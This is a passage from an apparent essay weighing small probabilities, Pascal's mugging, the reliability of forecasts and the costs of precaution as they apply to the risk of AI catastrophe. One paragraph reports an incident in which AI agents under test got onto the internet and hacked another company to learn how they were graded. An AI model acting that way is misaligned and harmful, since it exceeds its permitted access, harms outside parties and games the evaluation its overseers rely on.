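Kosonen shows that discounters are also open to a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for nothing. Suppose you ignore probabilities below 1 in 1,000, and you own a lottery ticket with a 1.5-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000. You know that if it wins, a dealer will offer to swap the $1,000 for a coin toss that pays $10,000 on heads, and that you will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore gives you a 0.75-in-1,000 chance of $10,000, which you count as worthless because it is below your threshold. The dealer now offers, for $1, to replace your ticket with an identical one that comes without the later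 swap. You value the new ticket at $1.50, so you pay. But you could have had the same chance of $1,000 for free by keeping the first ticket and turning down the swap.

A discounter could try to avoid this by resolving in advance to refuse the swap, or by never thinking ahead. Kosonen argues that the first policy gives untenable results in other cases, and that a dealer can exploit the second by making the offers in a different order. A discounter will also pay a fixed sum to raise a probability from just under the threshold to just over it, however small the increase. Kosonen considers this less serious, because the discounter at least gets something for the money.

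Few people will ever meet such a dealer. The money pump matters more as evidence that a discounter's valuations depend on how the chances are grouped, which is the same problem as in the calendar case.

### Fifty thousand trades

Giving up on discounting doesn't get rid of the trouble. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has some unwelcome feature. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works with a probability of only 99.9%. The next ticket is good for 100 years and is again only 0.1% less likely to work, and so on:

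| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | About 1 in 5 sextillion |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, and each looks like a bargain. Whoever accepts them all dies that night.

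The proof generalises the story. Suppose a big enough increase in the prize can always outweigh a slight drop in its probability. Then, starting from any sure prize, the devil can find a better ticket that is slightly less likely to work, then a better one than that, and so on until the probability is as small as he likes. If A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last ticket is better than the sure prize.

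There are only three ways to respond. A reckless person accepts the conclusion and gives up a sure good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, which many philosophers call fanaticism. A timid person refuses some trade along the way, rejecting slightly worse odds no matter how much larger the prize. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

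Maximising expected value with unbounded utility is reckless, while bounding utility and discounting small probabilities are both timid. Timidity causes problems even when no probability is remote. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a change makes a win save ten times as many lives in 99 cases out of 100, and one fewer in the other case. Almost anyone would welcome this change, and would welcome it again each time it was repeated. After 1,000 repetitions affecting the same cases, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving a colossal number of people and a 0.1% chance of a win that saves nobody. Somebody who is timid about small changes to a 10% chance has to object to one of these changes, but it is hard to say which.

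People who ignore very small probabilities can still end up accepting long shots. With Buffon's threshold, the dying person accepts about 9,200 trades and is left with a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving the night. With Monton's, the person accepts about 35,200 trades and is left with a chance of 1 in 2 quadrillion. A low threshold therefore permits nearly all the gambles that made expected value look absurd, but raising it means ignoring risks that most people take seriously.

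Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must either reject some very plausible principles or accept that a gamble like the St Petersburg game is better than any prize it could yield. Whatever they won, they would rather trade it for a new ticket. Reckless people should also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however slim, to any finite reward. Pointing out the problems with discounting small probabilities therefore doesn't give them a way to avoid the mugger.

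Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism leave some pairs of options unranked, so that either choice is rationally permissible. Tarsney argues that a rule that always requires people to refuse tiny improvements in the odds conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not run in circles, people should prefer a clearly better prospect, and any outcome could be improved or made worse. The arguments for requiring people to accept these improvements need more contentious premises.

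In a related proposal, Tarsney says that people must reject stochastically dominated options but may otherwise choose as they like. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. *Expected Value Fanaticism* also lists stochastic dominance among the alternatives to maximising expected value.

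This is less permissive than it sounds for somebody who is already unsure how well the world will go. Suppose you can save 100 lives for certain or take a chance p of saving 10 million, and events outside your control will shift the total by roughly a million lives either way. Saving the 100 raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most about 1 in 20,000. The gamble raises the chance of reaching a middling total by about half of p. If extreme totals are not too rare, the gamble therefore dominates once p is above about 1 in 10,000, and you must take it. If p is lower, you may refuse the gamble however large the prize.

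The cut-off here comes from the uncertainty and the size of the sacrifice, so nobody has to pick it. If the sure option saved only one life, the cut-off would fall to about 1 in a million. On this view, Pascal may either refuse the mugger or pay him.

### The size of real risks

None of this gives a reason to dismiss a catastrophe unless its probability is actually tiny. Kosonen compares published estimates for the next hundred years with the proposed thresholds. Some of them are Toby Ord's:

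| Risk over 100 years | Estimate | Above 1 in 10,000 (Buffon)? | Above 1 in a million? | Above 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, all causes (Ord) | 1 in 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe from AI (Ord) | 1 in 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, cautious estimate | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction from a pandemic, average of two low estimates | 1 in 22,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
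| Extinction from an asteroid at least 10 km wide | 1 in 15 billion | No | No | Yes |

Only the asteroid is remote by everyday standards, partly because astronomers have already found nearly all the objects of that size. A 1% chance that AI causes extinction is far above all of these thresholds. The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* objects to using the label for risks as high as 10%, since the same reasoning would make Russian roulette acceptable if the gun had enough chambers. It suggests reserving the label for risks below about 1 in 10,000.

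Ordinary safety work guards against much smaller probabilities. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Airlines nevertheless fit a second engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan before each take-off how they would respond to one. Any single briefing is very unlikely to save anybody. Engineers inspect buildings that almost certainly won't collapse, and citizens vote in elections with more than 10 million voters, where the chance of casting the deciding vote can be below 1 in a million. If it were irrational to act on such small chances, all these people would be falling for a version of Pascal's mugging, but most of us think they are being prudent.

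*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that these precautions take little effort. Wearing a seat belt is like picking up a free lottery ticket, whereas the worry about fanaticism is that it could require any sacrifice at all. At the American value of $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-a-million chance of one death is worth $10, which is enough to justify wearing a seat belt but not giving up driving.

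The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify rounding down to zero. If a probability of 1 in a million counts when the precaution requires little sacrifice, it also counts when the precaution requires a large one, and the question is then whether the benefit is large enough. Lowering the chance that all 8 billion people die by 1 in a million would save 8,000 expected lives, worth $80 billion at the same value per life. People who wear seat belts might still refuse a sacrifice of that size, but their objection to paying $80 billion would have to be about something other than the small probability.

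### The chance of making a difference

A high baseline risk does not by itself rule out a Pascal's mugging, though. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending all of humanity to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. He argues that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%. You should still keep the wallet, because paying him has only a minuscule chance of changing the result.

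Whether work on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging therefore depends on the chance that the proposed action prevents a catastrophe, so showing that catastrophe is likely is not enough to answer the objection. One person's chance of preventing it can be very small. Kosonen uses rough published estimates to work out how much a $10,000 donation would lower the chance of catastrophe over the next century. The reduction is 1 in 10 billion if the money goes to AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion for pandemic prevention and 1 in 33,000 trillion for asteroid detection. All of these are far below 1 in a million, but only the last is below Monton's threshold. Somebody who works in the field, or who knows people with influence over governments and AI companies, could have a much better chance than the donor.

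A precautionary action might also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The stranger in the alley either fixes the coin or does nothing, but people who work on AI risk often believe that some respected projects in the field make a catastrophe more likely, and they disagree about which ones. If a project has a 3-in-a-billion chance of averting a catastrophe and a 2-in-a-billion chance of causing one, it lowers the risk by only 1 in a billion. If the figures are reversed, it raises the risk by the same amount. Someone who is unsure which chance is larger has a reason to hold back even without ignoring small probabilities.

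Tarsney would object to framing the question around making a difference, because we should care about how things turn out. On that view, the donor is choosing between two slightly different chances of survival, neither of them small. But Tarsney also expects anyone who refuses to bet everything on a tiny chance to feel the same about betting it on a tiny change in a middling chance. The story of God's coin supports this, since the stranger's offer is no more persuasive when it would improve a 50% chance.

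That reaction is difficult to turn into a rule. Kosonen tries dividing the possibilities into three: the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, it doesn't happen whatever the donor does, or the donation determines whether it happens. A discounter could then ignore the third possibility. But an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and there is no reason to prefer this division to a finer one. Dividing the possibilities by their value instead can lead someone to choose an option that is never better than an alternative and sometimes worse.

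### When many people act together

Kosonen's main objection to ignoring one's own tiny chance is that everybody else can do the same. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and 5 million people each operate a launcher that has an independent 1-in-2-million chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. But if firing has some small downside and each person ignores chances below 1 in a million, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

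Kosonen argues that to avoid the asteroid problem, discounters have to ask whether the group has an appreciable chance of making a difference. A donor's $10,000 lowers the risk from AI by 1 in 10 billion, but $1 billion from many donors would lower it by about 1 in 100,000. This is above the 1-in-a-million line, although still below Buffon's threshold. Discounters who think as a group therefore lose their reason for ignoring the donation.

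Considering everyone's decisions together does not strengthen the case for paying the mugger. If a million people each pay him, their chances don't add up, because they all depend on whether he has magic powers. The launchers are different, since each might succeed where the others fail. Research and safety measures are somewhere in between. Several teams working on different approaches are more like the launchers, while a thousand donations to a project based on one mistaken idea are more like a thousand payments to the mugger.

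Philosophers give different reasons why one person should reason on behalf of a group. Some think that groups have reasons to act, and that these give their members reasons to do their part. Others hold that a contribution can help bring about a result without being decisive. Kosonen also points out unsolved problems, such as who belongs to the group and how anyone could know what choices its other members face. If the group includes distant strangers, then whether you should fire your launcher may depend on how many people on other planets have launchers.

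A government largely avoids these questions because it can decide on the whole programme at once. Shulman and Thornley expect their programme to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's threshold and far above the others. A private donor might defend ignoring a 1-in-10-billion chance, but an official who accepts the 1-in-1,000 estimate can't reject the programme on the same grounds.

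## Distrust of the stated probability

An official can also turn down Shulman and Thornley's programme by rejecting the 1-in-1,000 estimate. The official is then objecting that nobody knows how large the risk is, rather than claiming that it is small.

Some of the people who state probabilities of catastrophe distrust them too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20% but calls such estimates wild guesses based on gut feeling. Other estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

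A person can consistently answer "5%" in a survey and then object to using that number in a cost-benefit analysis, because the number may be only a guess. Suppose two engineers each give a dam a 5% chance of failing within ten years. One has records of 400 similar dams, 20 of which failed in their first decade. The other has never seen a dam like it, thinks failure is unlikely but possible, and picks a number that sounds about right. Both estimates lead to the same expected loss, but only the first engineer could justify 5% rather than 0.5%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes this complaint about AI, calling existential risk a speculative hypothesis rather than a demonstrated probability.

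### No reference class and no theory

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object only to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction, not to academics or companies making them. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence. A forecaster could support a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement.

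A reference class is a set of similar past cases. Car insurers have a good one because many people have driven similar cars in similar places, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For political events, a reference class is harder to choose. No country had left the euro by 2015, so someone forecasting a Greek exit had to decide whether it was more like a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

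Forecasters can sometimes calculate a risk from theory when there are no past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, because the risk depends on future inventions and on what governments do. Some researchers assume that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, we couldn't infer from that whether people could control it.

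Even a large amount of data may not make an estimate of extinction risk much more reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of attacks falls in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. If that pattern held for death tolls up to the world's population, terrorists would have a 3-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction within 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A very slight change in the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

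That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among superforecasters, generalists with proven records on short-range questions. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

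The framing of a survey question can matter even more. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. titotal also describes a "humility bias". Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and so give Yellowstone a 5% chance of a catastrophic eruption in the next 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Some of the AI researchers who answered 5% may have reasoned the same way.

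Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it must be able to explain why to those who lose out. It cannot do so by citing forecasters' estimate of, say, a 5% risk unless the forecasters can explain how they reached that number.

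However, the same principle protects people endangered by the technology. They could reasonably reject a company's belief that its system is safe enough to build, and the company has no better-founded probability to offer. The principle favors the company only if a ban counts as an imposition and exposure to a possible catastrophe does not.

### Why a good track record is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good track record justifies trusting an unexplained estimate of extinction risk. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that nobody can wait to see whether an extinction forecast was right. They add that the usual methods of scoring forecasts hardly detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events.

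Two common ways to score a forecast are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. The same forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

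Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is 1 in a million. F is better, but how many forecasts would it take to be 95% sure that F gets the better score?

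Only one question in 100 is about an event rare enough for F and G to treat differently, and even then the difference in their expected scores is tiny. Meanwhile luck moves each score by about 0.3 per question. Averaging over more questions reduces the effect of luck, but only with the square root of their number, so making it 10 times smaller takes 100 times as many questions. Writing ε for G's floor of 0.01, the rough orders of magnitude are:

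| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | ε², or 1 in 10,000 | ε³, or 1 in a million |
| Questions needed | 1/ε⁴, or 100 million | 1/ε⁶, or 1 trillion |

The Brier score needs more questions because it squares errors that are already small. Since nobody will ever answer 100 million questions, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is impossible to detect when a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks.

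That conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers come largely from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Large exaggerations can be detected with even fewer. Suppose someone assigns a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If the forecasts are right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the events happens, but if the true chances are 1 in a million, almost certainly none will. The lack of a reference class is a more serious problem, because a forecaster could excel on 300 questions about plane crashes and volcanoes and we still wouldn't know whether that skill extends to AI.

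Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high number can signal commitment. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind does better to report a number near the top of it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate. titotal lists some, such as a tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present and a wish to avoid distressing information.

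### Deciding without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a probability still have one in mind, and that words such as "negligible" obscure it. Stating numbers also lets people track changes in opinion. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Wars between neighbors have many more precedents than extinction from AI, so this example only weakly supports forecasts about AI.

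Comparing numbers can also help two people find what they disagree about. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10,000 and another at 10%. If AI agents shut down a national power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to 1 in 1,000 and the second only to 10.2%, because the second already expected something like it. Both would then know which event to watch for, even if neither can justify their starting number.

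A more basic reply is that unreliable estimates give no reason to assume that the risk is low. An official who refuses the $10 million repair because nobody can estimate the dam's chance of failure is acting as though that chance were below 1 in 2,500, the break-even point. That is also an estimate, and it has no more evidence behind it than the engineer's. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with past technologies, an inference that amounts to choosing a reference class.

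Another reader argued that the baseline risk from AI is poorly defined, a problem that better forecasters couldn't fix. An astronomer can say how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. This doesn't make the danger smaller, but it is a good reason to ask forecasters about particular policies, such as the risk with and without a licensing law.

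### What the critics have said since

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* and extended it to the rest of the cost-benefit calculation, arguing that the consequences of each policy, including doing nothing, are as uncertain as the probabilities. They also distinguish licensing AI developers, which restricts people's freedom, from funding research on defenses, which doesn't. That November, Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, listed measures that both they and people who expect much faster progress support, including transparency rules, independent audits and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored.

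Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views in 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. In his earlier slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan had answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

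Kapoor and Narayanan now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see an urgent need for policies to prevent loss of control. They still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and note that these incidents became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm. None of this provides a reference class or a theory for extinction, so their objection to the numbers is unaffected. But both errors they admit made AI look safer than it was, whereas their 2024 essay considered only how forecasters might overstate the danger.

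### Pulling a high estimate towards a modest one

Someone who distrusts an estimate can give it less weight instead of ignoring it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained how in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. A beer-rating website applies the same idea by treating every beer as if it already had ten reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for the whole site. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets

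(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97 stars

With 100 five-star reviews it would get 4.88.

The ten imaginary reviews are a prior, meaning what you would believe before seeing the new evidence. Karnofsky uses a prior in the same way for claims about how much good an action would do. Suppose that, in your experience, the value of actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two-thirds of actions fall between −1 and 1. Someone then claims that a new action is worth 10. If the error in that claim also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s, your best estimate is

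10 ÷ (1 + s²)

| Typical error in the claim (s) | Best estimate of the action's value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

The same reasoning also justifies refusing Pascal's mugger. If the mugger claims that paying is worth X, and the claim's typical error is also X, the best estimate of the value of paying is X ÷ (X² + 1). A promise of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001, so the mugger makes the offer less attractive by promising more. Karnofsky points out that assuming a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless would not be enough, because the mugger could offset this by promising 10,000 times as much.

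The same method works on orders of magnitude, so it can be applied to a stated probability. Suppose your prior for a catastrophe is 0.01%, give or take a factor of 10, and a forecaster whose typical error is also a factor of 10 says 10%. Your new estimate should be about 0.3%, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If the forecaster's typical error is a factor of 100, your new estimate should be about 0.04%.

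The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the prior. If you had started from 1% instead of 1 in 10,000, the first forecaster would have moved you to about 3%. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's post, showed that the spread of the prior matters too. He took an estimate that a health charity saves a life for $100, and assumed that this would put it among the best 5% of such charities. The prior expectation is then about $260 per life if most charities lie within a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, and about $4,500 if they span a 10,000-fold range. Karnofsky accepts that people can reasonably argue about reference classes, and relies on intuition where formulas are too rough. The adjustment is therefore as hard to check as the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

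Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates, but not with assuming a bell curve for everything. On a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that an extreme claim is almost always a mistake. But very deadly terrorist attacks are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Ord also pointed out that the adjustment works in both directions, so an estimate below the average should go up.

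Karnofsky's argument is strongest against the claim that any chance of preventing extinction, however small, outweighs everything else, and weaker against a stated probability of 5%. The mugger can exaggerate without limit, but a forecaster can't give a probability above 100%, so a 5% estimate is at most 20 times too low, though it can be far too high. Karnofsky also gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, so independent evidence for a high risk would reduce the adjustment.

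### When a few models produce most of the risk

Suppose you find ten models of AI risk equally believable. Nine of them give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the tenth gives 50%. The mean is 5.1%, even though no model gives a number close to that. The tenth model accounts for 98% of the mean. You could honestly answer "5%" in a survey while thinking the risk is probably tiny.

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, finds a less extreme version of this pattern in real estimates. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. For example, safe systems would have to be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and a power-seeking AI would have to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

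Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random person's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, was 1.6%. The results lean towards the low end because one low answer greatly reduces the product, and high answers can't undo that. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%.

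Expected-value calculations need the ordinary mean, though. With the ten models above and 8 billion lives at stake, the expected number of deaths is about 407 million. Using the geometric mean of 0.19% would give only about 15 million. Drawing each step's answer independently, as Bates does, leaves the ordinary mean roughly where it was, so the simulations show that the expected loss comes mostly from a minority of the possibilities, not that it is lower than people thought. The argument is about how much weight to give the 50% model, since cutting its weight from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 would lower the mean from 5.1% to 0.6%.

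Bates acknowledges that the method assumes the steps are unrelated. titotal shows how this can go wrong with the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver probably went wrong by ignoring how much success at one stage improved Trump's chances at the next. Bates also doesn't think 1.6% is low enough to ignore, and compares it to a 1.6% chance of dying from donating bone marrow to a stranger. Bates expects that most precautions worth taking at the higher estimate would still be worth taking at 1.6%.

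### Mistakes in reassuring arguments

Distrust can also make a risk estimate go up. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

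Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at about one in a billion, but its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong. Even weapons physicists, who have strong reasons to be careful, have made large mistakes. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction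 involving one form of lithium.

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. A safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a gap. The analysis had relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was lower still, below one in a trillion per year, but the collider had been running for five years by then.

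Physicists objected to this way of reasoning. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, the European physics laboratory, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano complained that he could apply Ord's 1-in-1,000 chance of error "to everything". Ord answered that it should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. Ord and colleagues also explain that nobody needs to worry about dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for it to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. They add that independent arguments for safety can reduce the doubt but never remove it.

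The effect on a moderate estimate is much smaller. Suppose the reasoning behind an estimate has a 1-in-10 chance of being worthless, and the risk is 1% if it is:

| Stated probability | Probability after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.6% |

To lower a 5% estimate to below 0.1% in this way, you would have to be more than 98% sure that the estimate is worthless and have another reason to think that the risk is then close to zero. People who reject the 5% because AI forecasting is guesswork therefore can't replace it with one in a million, since defending that number would take much better knowledge of AI. They can still dispute the 1% in this example. Ord and colleagues concede that the risk if an argument is flawed is the hardest part to estimate, but they think anyone who sets it very low should justify doing so.

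### Which choice is more uncertain

Many people treat a guess differently from a well-founded probability even when the two numbers are the same. If you offer people a prize for drawing a red ball, most would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends a similar attitude, arguing that people should be more hesitant to act the less sure they are of the reasoning behind the action.

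Whether this favors doing nothing depends on where the uncertainty is. In the earlier dam example, a failure would cost $50 billion and the repair costs $10 million a year. Suppose the chance of failure is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 a year, and the repair is known to halve it. The expected annual cost could be as high as $100 million without the repair, but at most $60 million with it, including the repair itself. An official who dislikes ambiguity, and so compares the worst cases, would choose the repair.

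Now suppose everyone knows that the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, but the repair might remove anywhere from none to 80% of the risk. If it removes 40% on average, it is worth $20 million a year, twice its cost. Doing nothing has a known expected loss of $50 million a year, whereas the repair might leave that loss unchanged and cost another $10 million. The official who compares the worst-case figures now refuses the repair, even though it passes the expected-value test.

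With AI, both the baseline risk and the effect of precautions are unclear. This ambiguity can be a reason to slow down or to carry on, depending on whether someone is more troubled by not knowing how dangerous AI is or by not knowing what a slowdown would do. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the uncertain effect of precautions, and argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that limiting powerful AI to a few developers could make a catastrophe more likely.

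## What precaution costs

Someone can trust a 5% or even a 20% estimate of extinction risk and still oppose a halt to AI development, because a halt can cause deaths too. If AI would have led to a cure for a disease, a halt delays the cure and patients die in the meantime. In the dam example, the cost of acting was money, but some people think the deaths caused by halting AI would outweigh the deaths a halt would prevent.

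### Risks on both sides

Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. The principle restricts an activity until its backers show that it is safe, but the restriction can also carry an unproven risk of harm, so the principle rules that out too. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power means burning more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos can cause cancer.

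Spending on safety can cause deaths, because it can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. One estimate is one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending, and another is one for every $15 million. Sunstein endorses neither estimate, and economists dispute the effect, but the precautionary principle calls for action on unproven harms, so anyone who applies it has to take this one into account.

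A proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water shows how these harms can add up. Each year, it would have cost more than $200 million and saved between 5 and 112 lives. At $10 million per life, it was worth adopting if it saved more than 20 lives a year. But on the two estimates above, the spending could have caused 13 to 28 deaths a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells containing even more arsenic.

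Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that officials neglect distant risks and most people are too optimistic, so a rule that leans towards caution corrects a bias. Sunstein finds this plausible in some settings, but points out that health and the environment are often at stake on both sides of a dispute. Defenders can also say that we should give priority to whichever risk is greater. Sunstein agrees, but that amounts to weighing costs and benefits.

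The objection therefore defeats a general rule, but each particular precaution still has to be judged by the size of the risks involved, because two options can both be risky without being equally risky. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and someone who opposes a halt on these grounds has to show that halting would cause a comparable expected loss.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

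Japan's response to the Fukushima accident shows that a precaution can do harm. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and by May 2012 every reactor in the country was offline. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity. To avoid blackouts, the government asked regions to cut summer electricity use by as much as 15% and encouraged households to use fans or set air conditioners to 28°C.

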